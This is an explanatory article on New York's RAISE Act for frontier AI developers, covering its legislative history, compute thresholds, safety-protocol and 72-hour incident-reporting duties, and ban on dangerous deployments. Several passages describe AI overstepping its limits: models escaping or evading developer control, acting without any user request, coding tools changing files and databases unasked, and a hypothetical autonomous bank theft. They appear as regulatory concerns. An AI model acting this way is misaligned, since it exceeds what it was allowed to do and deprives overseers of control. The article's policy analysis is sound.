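# New York's RAISE Act, from its passage in June 2025 to the governor's amendments

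## What is the RAISE Act, and what happened to it?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law that regulates companies developing the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Large developers must publish plans for preventing disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the companies that must register with the state by that date, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

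Two Democrats sponsored the RAISE Act, State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assembly member Alex Bores of Manhattan. The Legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers pass changes she had agreed on with them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Those changes came in a second law, called a chapter amendment, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026. It repealed the original text and replaced it. The original bill would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the new version, which applies from January 2027, has no such rule.

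### Frontier models and training compute

A model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The computer goes through an enormous body of text in small pieces. It has the model predict each next piece, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After many trillions of pieces, the model can write, translate or program.

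People in the field use "frontier model" loosely for whatever is most capable at the moment, but a statute needs a firmer definition. The text that will apply, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, first defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 operations, which are elementary calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

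10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or a hundred trillion trillion. A specialized AI chip of 2023 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so a single chip would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand would need about 116 days. Real training runs use their chips at well below full speed, so they need more chips or more time. Engineers use a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion pieces, would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of New York's threshold.

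Lawmakers use this measure mainly because a developer can count it. The company plans its computing budget before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will cover the model. What the model will be able to do is harder to predict. More computing has also tended to produce more capable models, and it is expensive enough that the law doesn't cover small firms and most university laboratories.

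The amount of computing used in training is still only a stand-in for danger. Better training methods let later models do more with less computing, and a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, known as knowledge distillation, to get much of the ability at a fraction of the cost. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill passed in June 2025, covered models that met both a threshold of 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million, as well as distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make. The 2026 text drops the cost tests and the clause on distillation. It counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer toward the computing threshold, so a company cannot stay below it by treating those stages as separate.

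Above that line, a developer's duties also depend on its size. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a basic report on it and report critical safety incidents. Only developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also register and publish a safety framework. Buying an AI product does not make a business a developer.

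### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

New York's sponsors were working in the shadow of two California bills.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a test based on size and cost would burden large models even in harmless uses and miss small models in risky ones, giving the public a false sense of security.

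A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it requires frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law has been in force since January 2026 and does not forbid releasing a dangerous model.

Mondaq's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill*, a law-firm alert from the summer of 2025, traced the RAISE Act to the lessons of the failure of California's SB 1047. By the following spring, after the amendments, the closer comparison was California's SB 53. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the law firm Morrison Foerster found that the amended law and SB 53 require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York remains plainly stricter on the deadline for reporting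 incidents, which is 72 hours against California's 15 days.

### Forbidding a release and requiring disclosure

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it gives real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. The company publishes the finding, then releases the model anyway.

If the law forbids dangerous releases, a company can be held liable even if it disclosed the risk it found. A court can rule that the risk was unreasonable before anyone is harmed. If the law only requires disclosure, the release is lawful, but the company breaks the law if it hides or misstates what it found or departs from its published safety plan.

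The argument for a ban is that the public's protection would not depend on how cautious a particular company chooses to be. But the word "unreasonable" makes a ban hard to apply, because there is no agreed test for how much help with a pathogen is too much, or for how likely a disaster must be before a release becomes unlawful. A developer would have to guess before the release, and a judge would decide later, perhaps with hindsight. Developers might respond by being careful, or by holding back models that were safe.

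Disclosure avoids that problem because the company writes the standard. A regulator can check whether a document exists and whether its statements are true without deciding how dangerous the model is. Outsiders can compare companies' plans and complain about the weak ones. But a company with a weak plan still complies fully if it describes the plan honestly and follows it.

In practice the two kinds of rule overlap. The June 2025 bill combined its ban with substantial publication requirements. The 2026 text requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it does not. So if a company's framework says it will withhold any model that reaches a certain level of danger, the company has in effect imposed a ban on itself. It can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

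One clause of the 2026 text prohibits large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. Compliance depends on registration and payment of a fee, so a company that has filed the statement and paid may release a model without breaching the clause, however dangerous the model is.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles California's law but requires independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers. An audit gives the public a better reason to believe a company's disclosures, but it does not by itself stop a release.

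### Timeline

The 2025 legislative dates come from two bill-tracking services, in Open States' *S 6953* (2025) and BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). The bill's starting date in the Assembly comes from BillTrack50's *NY A06453* (2025). The dates of the second law come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Mondaq republished.

| Date | Event |
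|---|---|
| March 5, 2025 | Bores's bill, A6453, enters the Assembly |
| March 27, 2025 | Gounardes's matching bill, S6953, enters the Senate |
| June 3 and 9, 2025 | The sponsors revise the Senate bill twice; the second revision is S6953B |
| June 12, 2025 | Both chambers pass S6953B |
| December 9, 2025 | The Legislature delivers the bill to the governor |
| December 19, 2025 | Hochul signs it, with an approval memorandum |
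| January 6, 2026 | Lawmakers introduce the amending bill, S8828/A9449 |
| March 11, 2026 | The second chamber passes the amending bill |
| March 27, 2026 | Hochul signs it; it becomes Chapter 96 of the laws of 2026 |
| November 10, 2026 | The state opens its registration portal for large developers |
| November 17, 2026 | The attorney general announces a unit for AI enforcement |
| January 1, 2027 | The law takes effect; large developers must have registered |

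Sources differ on one of these dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was signed by Governor* (2026) begins its timeline of the amending bill on January 8, while Wiley gives January 6.

The original bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law on December 19, 2025. That day was March 19, 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. Read literally, the original text may therefore have been in force for about a week, until the second law moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

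### Two texts with one name

The passed bill is S6953B/A6453B, which both chambers approved in June 2025 and the governor signed in December. The amended Act is the text that replaced it in March 2026. Both are titled the "Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act", occupy Article 44-B of the General Business Law, and share section numbers. The same number can refer to different provisions, as with section 1421(2), which bans dangerous releases in the passed bill but requires companies to review their safety frameworks once a year in the amended Act.

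The confusion began with the official announcements, which described the agreed amendments but gave the passed bill's number. Hochul's office did this on the day of the signing, in a release that survives as EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, and the sponsors did the same in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Hochul's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the text of the passed bill, S6953B, still had limits of $10 million and $30 million.

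Lawyers then had to explain a law whose signed text was about to be replaced. Morrison Foerster warned its clients in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026) that, as of January 5, the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text. The Cybersecurity Law Report, a trade publication, distinguished the two versions as the "Signed Act" and the "Amended Act" in *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

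Other accounts of the Act were less careful or were published early. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the passed bill's reporting duties, which would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Under the amended Act, the reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* includes a note that it describes the law as it will stand after the amendments, but it combines the new $500 million revenue test with the old $100 million cost test and the old definition of disaster, a combination that appears in no version of the law.

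Some errors in accounts of the act are unrelated to the December deal. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* says companies must hire an independent auditor every year, but neither the passed bill nor the amended version requires this. The error probably comes from an earlier draft, since MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier versions required outside audits. The Mondaq alert also describes the threshold of 10^26 as operations per second, when it is the total for all of training. BillTrack50's machine-written summary of the passed bill defines a frontier model as one that crosses the computing threshold or costs more than $100 million, but the bill required both.

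A summary's terms and thresholds usually show which version it describes. The passed bill uses "critical harm", "safety and security protocol" and a threshold of 100 dead or injured, while the amended Act uses "catastrophic risk", "frontier AI framework" and a threshold of more than 50. The 72-hour deadline and the figure of 10^26 appear in both.

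## How did the bill pass the Legislature in June 2025?

The text that both chambers passed on June 12, 2025 was the third version of a bill that Bores had introduced in March. Each time a sponsor amends a bill, New York reprints it with a new letter after its number, and each version is called a print. Bores's A6453 became A6453A on May 16 and A6453B on June 9, according to Open States' *A 6453* (2025). Gounardes's Senate bill, S6953, started with the same text and also reached its B print on June 9.

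June 9 was close to the last possible day to change the bill. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* noted that the session was due to end on June 12. The state constitution requires members to have a bill in its final form for three legislative days before they vote on it, unless the governor waives the wait.

### What changed between March and June

The first print already required a published safety protocol and 72-hour incident reports, and it banned dangerous releases. The sponsors kept these core rules in the passed bill but rewrote much of the rest. The table compares the first print, as the New York State Senate published it, with the B print.

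| Subject | First print, March 2025 | B print, June 9, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled models | Any model distilled from a frontier model counts as a frontier model | Only if its computing cost exceeds $5 million |
| Computing cost | All computing used to train the model | The final training run only |
| Crimes by an AI model | Model acts with "limited human intervention" | Model acts with "no meaningful human intervention" |
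| Harm inflicted by another person | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Counts if the developer was a substantial factor, the person's conduct was foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm |
| Companies training their first covered model | Must publish a protocol before training | No duty before deployment |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
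| Employees who report risks | Protected from retaliation | No provision |
| Who receives protocols and incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of total computing cost, then 15% for later violations | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Federal law | Exceptions for preemption and for conflicting federal contracts | No provision |
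| Private lawsuits | No provision | The bill creates no right to sue |

Several of these edits narrowed the bill. Under the first print, if a large developer spent a few thousand dollars distilling a frontier model, the result was also a frontier model and carried the full set of duties. The $5 million floor excluded such models. Counting only the final training run also lowered a company's total, because developers run many experiments and abandoned attempts before it. A company that spent $60 million on that earlier work and $90 million on the final run would have crossed the $100 million line under the first definition but not under the second.

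The new penalties lowered the maximum for developers that had spent more than $200 million on computing and raised it for those that had spent less. At $200 million, both formulas give a maximum of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million and $150 million under the first print. For one that had just passed $100 million, the B print doubled the maximum, from $5 million to $10 million for a first violation.

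The sponsors also dropped two clauses meant to stop developers from evading liability. One would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto the people using its products. The other would have directed courts to disregard corporate structures that affiliated companies had set up to avoid liability.

The B print was stricter in a few places. It required developers to test whether a model could evade the control of its developer or user, and whether running it with more computing power would raise the risk. The first print included neither test. The B print also made an actual critical harm a reportable incident. The earlier definition had covered only events that showed an increased risk of one, such as the theft of a model's weights.

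### Audits, employees' rights and preemption

The largest deletion was the independent audit. Each year, a large developer would have had to hire an outside firm to assess its compliance with the law and its internal controls, and give the firm access to unredacted documents. The lead auditor would have signed the report, and the company would have published a redacted copy and sent it to the attorney general. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported that the requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. It also noted that, within days of the New York vote, an expert group advising California on frontier AI recommended third-party audits.

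Removing the audit may also explain the change in penalties. The first print required a developer to report its total computing cost to the attorney general alongside the audit, and calculated penalties as a percentage of that reported cost. Removing both the audit and the cost report left the bill without a reported figure for calculating penalties.

The B print left it to the companies and the attorney general to check compliance. Developers had to review their own protocols once a year and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, but did not have to let an outsider do so.

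The section on employees would have barred a large developer and its contractors from silencing or punishing anyone who warned the company or the attorney general about a serious risk of critical harm, even if the company was obeying the law. Workers could have asked a court for an injunction, and a company that retaliated could have owed each affected employee up to $10,000 per violation. Bores told MultiState that his office believed New York's Labor Law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

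That explanation has considerable merit. The Labor Law protects employees, and many independent contractors, who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The deleted section went further by expressly covering unpaid advisors working on catastrophic risk and by letting workers go straight to the attorney general. Under the Labor Law, workers are generally expected to make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body.

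The one-sentence preemption section said that the article would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it. Neither MultiState's account of the amendments nor Gounardes's statement on passage gives a reason for removing it. The deletion had little legal effect, because the U.S. Constitution makes valid federal law override conflicting state law whether or not the state law includes such a section. The exception for federal contracts mattered more, because it would have excused a developer from the bill's requirements where they strictly conflicted with the terms of its contract with a federal agency. The B print also added a severability section, under which the rest of the law would stand if a court struck down one part.

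Some reports wrongly said the passed bill required yearly third-party audits, which matches the first print of the bill. Reports also confused other clauses. O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo* (2025), a newsletter on New York politics, said the passed bill protected whistleblowers. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a law-firm note from July, still defined critical harm with the phrase "limited human intervention", which the sponsors had replaced before the vote. The passed bill did include the annual safety review that some reports mentioned, but the company would conduct it itself.

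Bores discussed the cuts openly in a June 24 radio interview, *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), which Capitol Pressroom advertised as including his account of how the bill "was curtailed during the amendment process".

### The case for the bill and against it

The sponsors mainly argued that the bill would make companies keep promises they had already made. Bores told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the bill largely copied voluntary commitments technology companies had made to the Biden administration and repeated at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. These included writing safety plans and testing models by trying to make them misbehave. He said the companies' later behavior "didn't add up to those commitments", and that the bill required less than they had promised.

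In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) argued for turning safety promises into law because a company that spends time and money on safety can fall behind a competitor that does not, and a legal minimum reduces the reward for cutting corners. He compared the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars. As evidence of danger, he cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

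Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, supported the bill. Its vice president of public policy, Adam Billen, told the IAPP that lawmakers had failed to act on the harms of social media and that the bill would avoid repeating that failure. *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (Zeff, 2025), a TechCrunch report, lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, among the bill's advocates and calls its passage a win for the AI safety movement.

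Some of the other support was less specific to the RAISE Act. Kristen Gonzalez, who chaired the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, held a press conference for a package of AI bills that included it. The New York State Senate listed the state AFL-CIO, the Public Employees Federation, Common Sense Media and two privacy groups among the advocates who joined her. Most of the package dealt with other subjects, such as employers' use of AI and liability for chatbots, so the advocates' presence is weak evidence of their views on the RAISE Act. Gonzalez and more than 50 other New York legislators had also written to the Speaker of the U.S. House to oppose a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, Pluribus News reported.

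The AI Alliance, an industry association whose members include IBM, Meta and Oracle, opposed the bill in a letter to legislative leaders. According to the IAPP, the association argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use of a model, and that holding them responsible for doing so would discourage open-source development, in which a company publishes a model for anyone to download and modify. It predicted that companies would stop offering advanced models in New York rather than build safer ones. It also called the safety protocol "busy work" because the bill set no clear standard for a satisfactory protocol.

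The B print partly addressed the complaint about foresight by counting a harm inflicted by another person only if that person's conduct had been reasonably foreseeable. This helped open-source developers less, because they can foresee that strangers will modify a published model but cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. The complaint about standards applied equally to both prints. Each required "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately" reduce the risk, and left developers, or a court in a dispute, to decide what those words required.

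Just before the vote, on June 9, Matthew Shelter (2025) wrote in *NEW POLL* that a survey by his firm, Beacon Research, had found 84% of New Yorkers in favor of the RAISE Act and 8% opposed. The article was an opinion piece that urged lawmakers to see the result as a political opportunity, and it described the bill as a requirement to test advanced AI for catastrophic risks such as disruption of the power grid. Few voters follow a technical bill in a state legislature, so most respondents were probably reacting to the pollster's description of it. A description that also mentioned the cost of compliance, or the chance of losing access to new models, might have produced a smaller majority. The poll is better evidence that New Yorkers liked the idea of safety testing than that they supported this particular bill.

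### Committees and votes

In the Assembly, the bill spent its first twelve weeks in the Committee on Science and Technology. On May 29, that committee sent it to the Codes Committee, which reviews bills that impose penalties, and Bores made his final amendments there. On June 11, the bill moved to Ways and Means, the Assembly's fiscal committee. The next day it went through the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the floor at the end of a session.

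The Senate's route was shorter. The bill stayed in the Internet and Technology Committee from March until June 12, when the Senate discharged it (took it from the committee without waiting for the committee to report it). The Senate Rules Committee then approved it 20 to 0, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025).

By June 9, Bores had 40 co-sponsors in the 150-seat Assembly, according to the New York State Senate's copy of the B print. Three were Republicans: Keith Brown, Michael Tannousis and Josh Jensen. BillTrack50 also lists a Republican senator, Anthony Palumbo, as a co-sponsor of the Senate bill, but doesn't show when he joined. The four Republicans were a small share of the co-sponsors, but they gave Bores some grounds for calling the bill bipartisan when he announced its passage.

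The Senate vote is a better measure of Republican support. The official transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), records 58 votes in favor and 1 against. Every Republican who voted was in favor. The vote against came from Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, who gave no explanation.

The Senate did not debate the bill, so the margin is little indication of how closely senators had examined it. The bill came up in a long run of end-of-session business, directly after one on a property-tax exemption in Nassau County. The clerk read the last section and called the roll, and Gounardes was the only senator to speak.

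He told the chamber that the bill was about the most expensive and powerful systems, which even their makers did not fully understand, and not about everyday use of chatbots. No law required the companies building these systems to have a safety plan. He cited an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published in the *New York Times* the week before, and presented it as a request for government to require safety plans and a way to "pull the plug". Amodei's essay favored mandatory transparency and opposed the proposed ban on state laws, but it argued for a federal standard and did not endorse New York's bill.

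Gounardes also said that AI was already "fully capable" of creating chemical and biological weapons. The evidence in his own press release was weaker, since OpenAI had described only help with planning for people who were already experts. His other claim, that New York would be the first state to require safety plans, was reasonable in June. MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025) quoted Bores making a similar claim. But California became the first by enacting SB 53 in September, before the New York bill had gone to the governor.

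After the vote, the Senate sent its bill, S6953B, to the Assembly, where Bores's identical bill, A6453B, was ready for the floor. Both chambers must pass the same bill for it to become law, so the Assembly substituted the Senate's bill for Bores's and passed it. The signed law therefore carries the Senate's number.

The Assembly passed S6953B later the same day. The reported vote was 119 to 22, although Open States gives no tally for the passage. The Senate's January 2026 vote was on the bill that replaced this text.

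## What would the bill as passed have required and forbidden?

The New York State Senate's print of S6953B is five pages long. Definitions take up more than half of it, and the duties fill about one page. The definitions determined which companies had duties, what kind of disaster those duties concerned, and what counted as deploying a model.

### Which companies the bill covered

The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a cost of more than $5 million. A company became a large developer once it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models.

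A company that trained one full-size frontier model passed the $100 million total because that model alone cost more than that. The total therefore mattered only for companies that worked by distillation. The companies and figures in this table are invented.

| Company | What it trained | Spending on frontier models | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One model with 3 × 10^26 operations for $150 million, and a distilled version of it for $6 million | $156 million | Yes, for both models |
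| B | A distilled version of A's large model for $6 million | $6 million | No |
| C | Five models for $80 million each, all below 10^26 operations, and a distilled version of A's large model for $6 million | $6 million | No |
| D | 17 distilled versions of A's large model for $6 million each | $102 million | Yes |
| E | One model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million | None | No |

Developers A and B could produce nearly identical small models at the same price, but only A would have had to publish a safety protocol for its model. The bill would not have covered C, which spent $406 million on training, because it counted only spending on frontier models.

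In a May 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, Bores said the distillation clause was largely a response to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had reported spending about $6 million to train a highly capable model. He thought that model would not have counted, because the OpenAI model it had learned from took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but he expected the clause to cover a future DeepSeek. He also stressed that the $100 million total was a separate threshold, and that a company below it had no duties. A future DeepSeek that copied a true frontier model for $6 million would therefore have been in B's position.

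Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix*, which opposed the bill, also argued that a spending test exempts some models because they are efficient, even if they are as capable as the models it covers. The test would also have weakened as computing became cheaper. The bill priced computing at the average published rate for renting it in the United States when training began, even for a company that owned its chips. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. Reaching 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours. That costs $139 million at $2 an hour but only $97 million at $1.40. At the lower price, a model could pass the threshold for operations and still not be covered by the bill.

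Bores said he had set the spending limit high so the bill would not cover startups. He also offered to replace the definition of a frontier model if industry and academics agreed on a better one.

He estimated that the bill would cover fewer than ten companies, or perhaps slightly more. The initial number may have been lower. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause reading by a supporter of the bill, used Epoch AI's estimates and found only one existing model that had probably passed 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok 3. Mowshowitz also quoted a trade group that called the bill "an eviction notice for New York’s 9,000 AI startups". A startup would have had no duties unless it spent $100 million on frontier models, although it could have suffered if a large developer withheld a model it relied on.

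The bill applied to any frontier model that a company developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and Bores said that offering an app to New Yorkers would be enough. If a developer sold all its rights in a frontier model, the duties passed to the buyer. Universities were exempt to the extent that they were doing academic research.

### What counted as critical harm

To count as critical harm, a disaster had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do $1 billion or more of damage to money or property. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The harm also had to come about in one of two ways:

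- Someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- An AI model acted with no meaningful human intervention, and its conduct would have been a crime if a person had done it. The crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or it had to consist of soliciting or helping such a crime.

If a model acting on its own broke into several banks and moved $1.2 billion out of customers' accounts, that would be critical harm. The same theft would not count if a gang directed the model through each step, because people would be in control and would have used none of the listed weapons.

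The bill left out most large cyberattacks directed by a person. Bores told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that it did not require developers to plan for cyber risk, because the capability was already widespread and "maybe that ship has sailed". The text was somewhat broader than he described, since it covered sufficiently damaging cyberattacks that a model carried out by itself. The host, Nathan Labenz, called this category "automated crime", and Bores said he would adopt the phrase. A later statement from the sponsors on the New York State Senate's website referred to "automated criminal activity".

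Because the bill compared the model with a human criminal, courts would not have had to decide whether software can intend anything. But a judge would have had to infer from the model's behavior what a person doing the same things would have intended. That would have been difficult, because the same act can be a crime or an accident depending on the person's state of mind.

The bill did not define "materially enabled". Bores said a developer would not be responsible if its model gave only the overview of a nuclear weapon that anyone could find through Google. The model had to make a real difference to someone's ability to cause the harm.

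In the Assembly debate, Jacob Blumencranz asked whether the bill would fail to cover an AI system that brought down a plane with 87 passengers. Bores answered that existing law already dealt with liability after a disaster, and that this bill addressed which disasters a developer had to plan for. He accepted that any threshold involved a choice. His answer is sound on compensation, but the bill still did not require a developer to plan for a foreseeable attack that would kill 87 people.

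When another person inflicted the harm, the three conditions from the June rewrite applied. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be a foreseeable "probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design, better security or a safety protocol had to be a reasonable way to prevent or reduce the harm.

Suppose a group consulted a chatbot while making a pathogen and then killed 500 people with it. If a textbook would have helped the group just as much, the chatbot was probably not a substantial factor. If the developer's own tests had shown the model giving this kind of help, the misuse was easier to foresee. If a filter that other companies already used would have blocked the answers, the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm.

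The words "probable consequence" could have been hard to apply in such a case. Any one user is very unlikely to build a pathogen, but among hundreds of millions of users, it may be likely that someone will try. The bill did not specify which of these probabilities a court should consider.

### Duties before and after deployment

The bill would have required a large developer to write and implement a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm. It also had to describe cybersecurity measures against theft or misuse of the model, including by "sophisticated actors". Bores said that phrase meant foreign governments, and that ordinary corporate security would probably not be enough.

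The protocol had to set out the developer's testing procedure in detail. The tests had to examine whether someone could increase the danger by modifying the model, giving it more computing power, combining it with other software or using it to create another frontier model. They also had to cover misuse and the possibility that the model would escape human control. The developer had to name senior employees responsible for compliance.

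A developer would then have had to publish the protocol conspicuously, with any permitted redactions, and send the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. If either asked for the full protocol, the developer could have withheld only what federal law required it to. Because of a drafting error, this clause names the attorney general twice, but the intended meaning is clear enough.

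The company would have had to keep the full protocol, a record of every revision, and its records of tests and their results for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The right of access covered only the protocol, so the attorney general would probably have needed a subpoena or a lawsuit to see the test results.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, the American Enterprise Institute asked why a company with working safeguards should keep records for five years. One good reason is that harm may appear long after a release, and a court judging whether the company behaved reasonably would need to know what its tests had shown at the time.

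Finally, before deploying a model, a company would have had to implement, not just describe, "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

These duties depended on deployment. If a large developer trained a model, judged it too dangerous to use and kept it on a server, the bill did not require a protocol for protecting it from theft. The developer would still have had to report a theft, because the reporting duty applied to frontier models, deployed or not.

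Once a year, the developer had to review its protocol in light of changes in its models and in industry practice. If it made a material change, it had to publish the new version.

It also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general and the homeland security division within 72 hours. An actual critical harm always counted as an incident. So did four kinds of event, if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm:

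- a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a frontier model

The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident or learned enough to reasonably believe one had happened. A company with good evidence at noon on Monday that someone had copied its weights would have had until noon on Thursday to report it, even if its investigation was unfinished. The report needed only the date, the reason the event qualified and a short, plain description. Mowshowitz wrote a two-sentence sample to show how little work this involved. The bill did not require anyone to publish the reports.

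The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) complained that the definition was ambiguous and would make developers track theoretical incidents. The bill would not have required that, because every incident had to be an actual event. The definition was ambiguous, though. Labenz pointed out that AI coding tools already changed files and databases in ways their users had not requested. Bores replied that such an event would not count unless it increased the risk of a disaster, and he relied largely on the companies to judge that. They might have judged it differently, since even harmless disobedience can suggest that a more powerful model will be hard to control.

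Finally, the bill would have barred developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions "in or regarding" the documents it required. A chief executive who lied in an interview about the company's protocol would therefore have broken the rule, even if the protocol was accurate.

Opponents called the burdens on developers unworkable in a letter to legislative leaders, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. In the Assembly, Bores cited an opponent's memo, which estimated that compliance would take one full-time employee. That estimate came from a single analyst and deserves little weight. It also leaves out what could be the largest burden, having to hold back a finished model.

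### The ban on dangerous deployments

Section 1421(2) barred large developers from deploying any frontier model whose deployment would pose an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill's definition of "deploy" included a company's own use of the model, except to train or develop that model, evaluate it or other frontier models, or comply with federal or state law. This was wider than Mowshowitz's reading, which took the word to mean giving outsiders access.

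Under the bill, testing a new model didn't count as deploying it, but letting employees use it to run the business did. Using the model to help build its successor also seems to have counted, because the exception for development covered only "the frontier model", while the exception for evaluation mentioned other models too. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that he included internal use because more of the risk was coming from it. Companies might use their most dangerous models only internally.

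Accounts of the bill disagreed about who would judge the risk. MultiState described a ban on releasing models that "the developer determines" to be too risky. In TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025), Bores similarly said that companies could not release a model if their own testing showed an unreasonable risk. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide what was unreasonable.

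The bill's text matches neither account. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law-firm summary, kept the bill's neutral wording, which did not specify who would decide whether a risk was unreasonable. The developer would have decided first, because it did not need the state's permission to release a model. If the attorney general disagreed, the attorney general would have had to sue, and a court would then have decided. A company could still have lost in court if its tests found nothing because they were careless.

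The bill gave the attorney general no power to write rules or set a numerical limit on risk. The attorney general would still have had considerable influence by choosing which companies to sue, and a company might well have changed its plans to avoid a public case.

The state could have sued before anyone was hurt, but it would often have acted late. Developers would not have had to announce a planned release or submit test results, so the attorney general might have learned of a dangerous model only after customers were using it. If the model ran on the company's own servers, a court could still have ordered the company to withdraw it.

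The hardest part of the ban to interpret was the word "unreasonable". Bores said the bill used the "reasonable person" standard, which appears throughout American law. In negligence cases, courts often weigh the likelihood and size of a harm against the burden of preventing it. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a month's work on a filter would cut that chance to 1 in 10,000. The filter would lower the expected number of deaths from 1 to 0.1, so a court could reasonably ask why the company did not delay the release to do that work.

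Nobody can measure these probabilities well. In a more extreme example from Labenz, a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people is equivalent, on average, to 100 deaths. No existing test can show that a model's risk is below 1 in 100,000, and testers often cannot tell whether they have found everything a model can do. Even a careful developer might not know whether it was over the limit.

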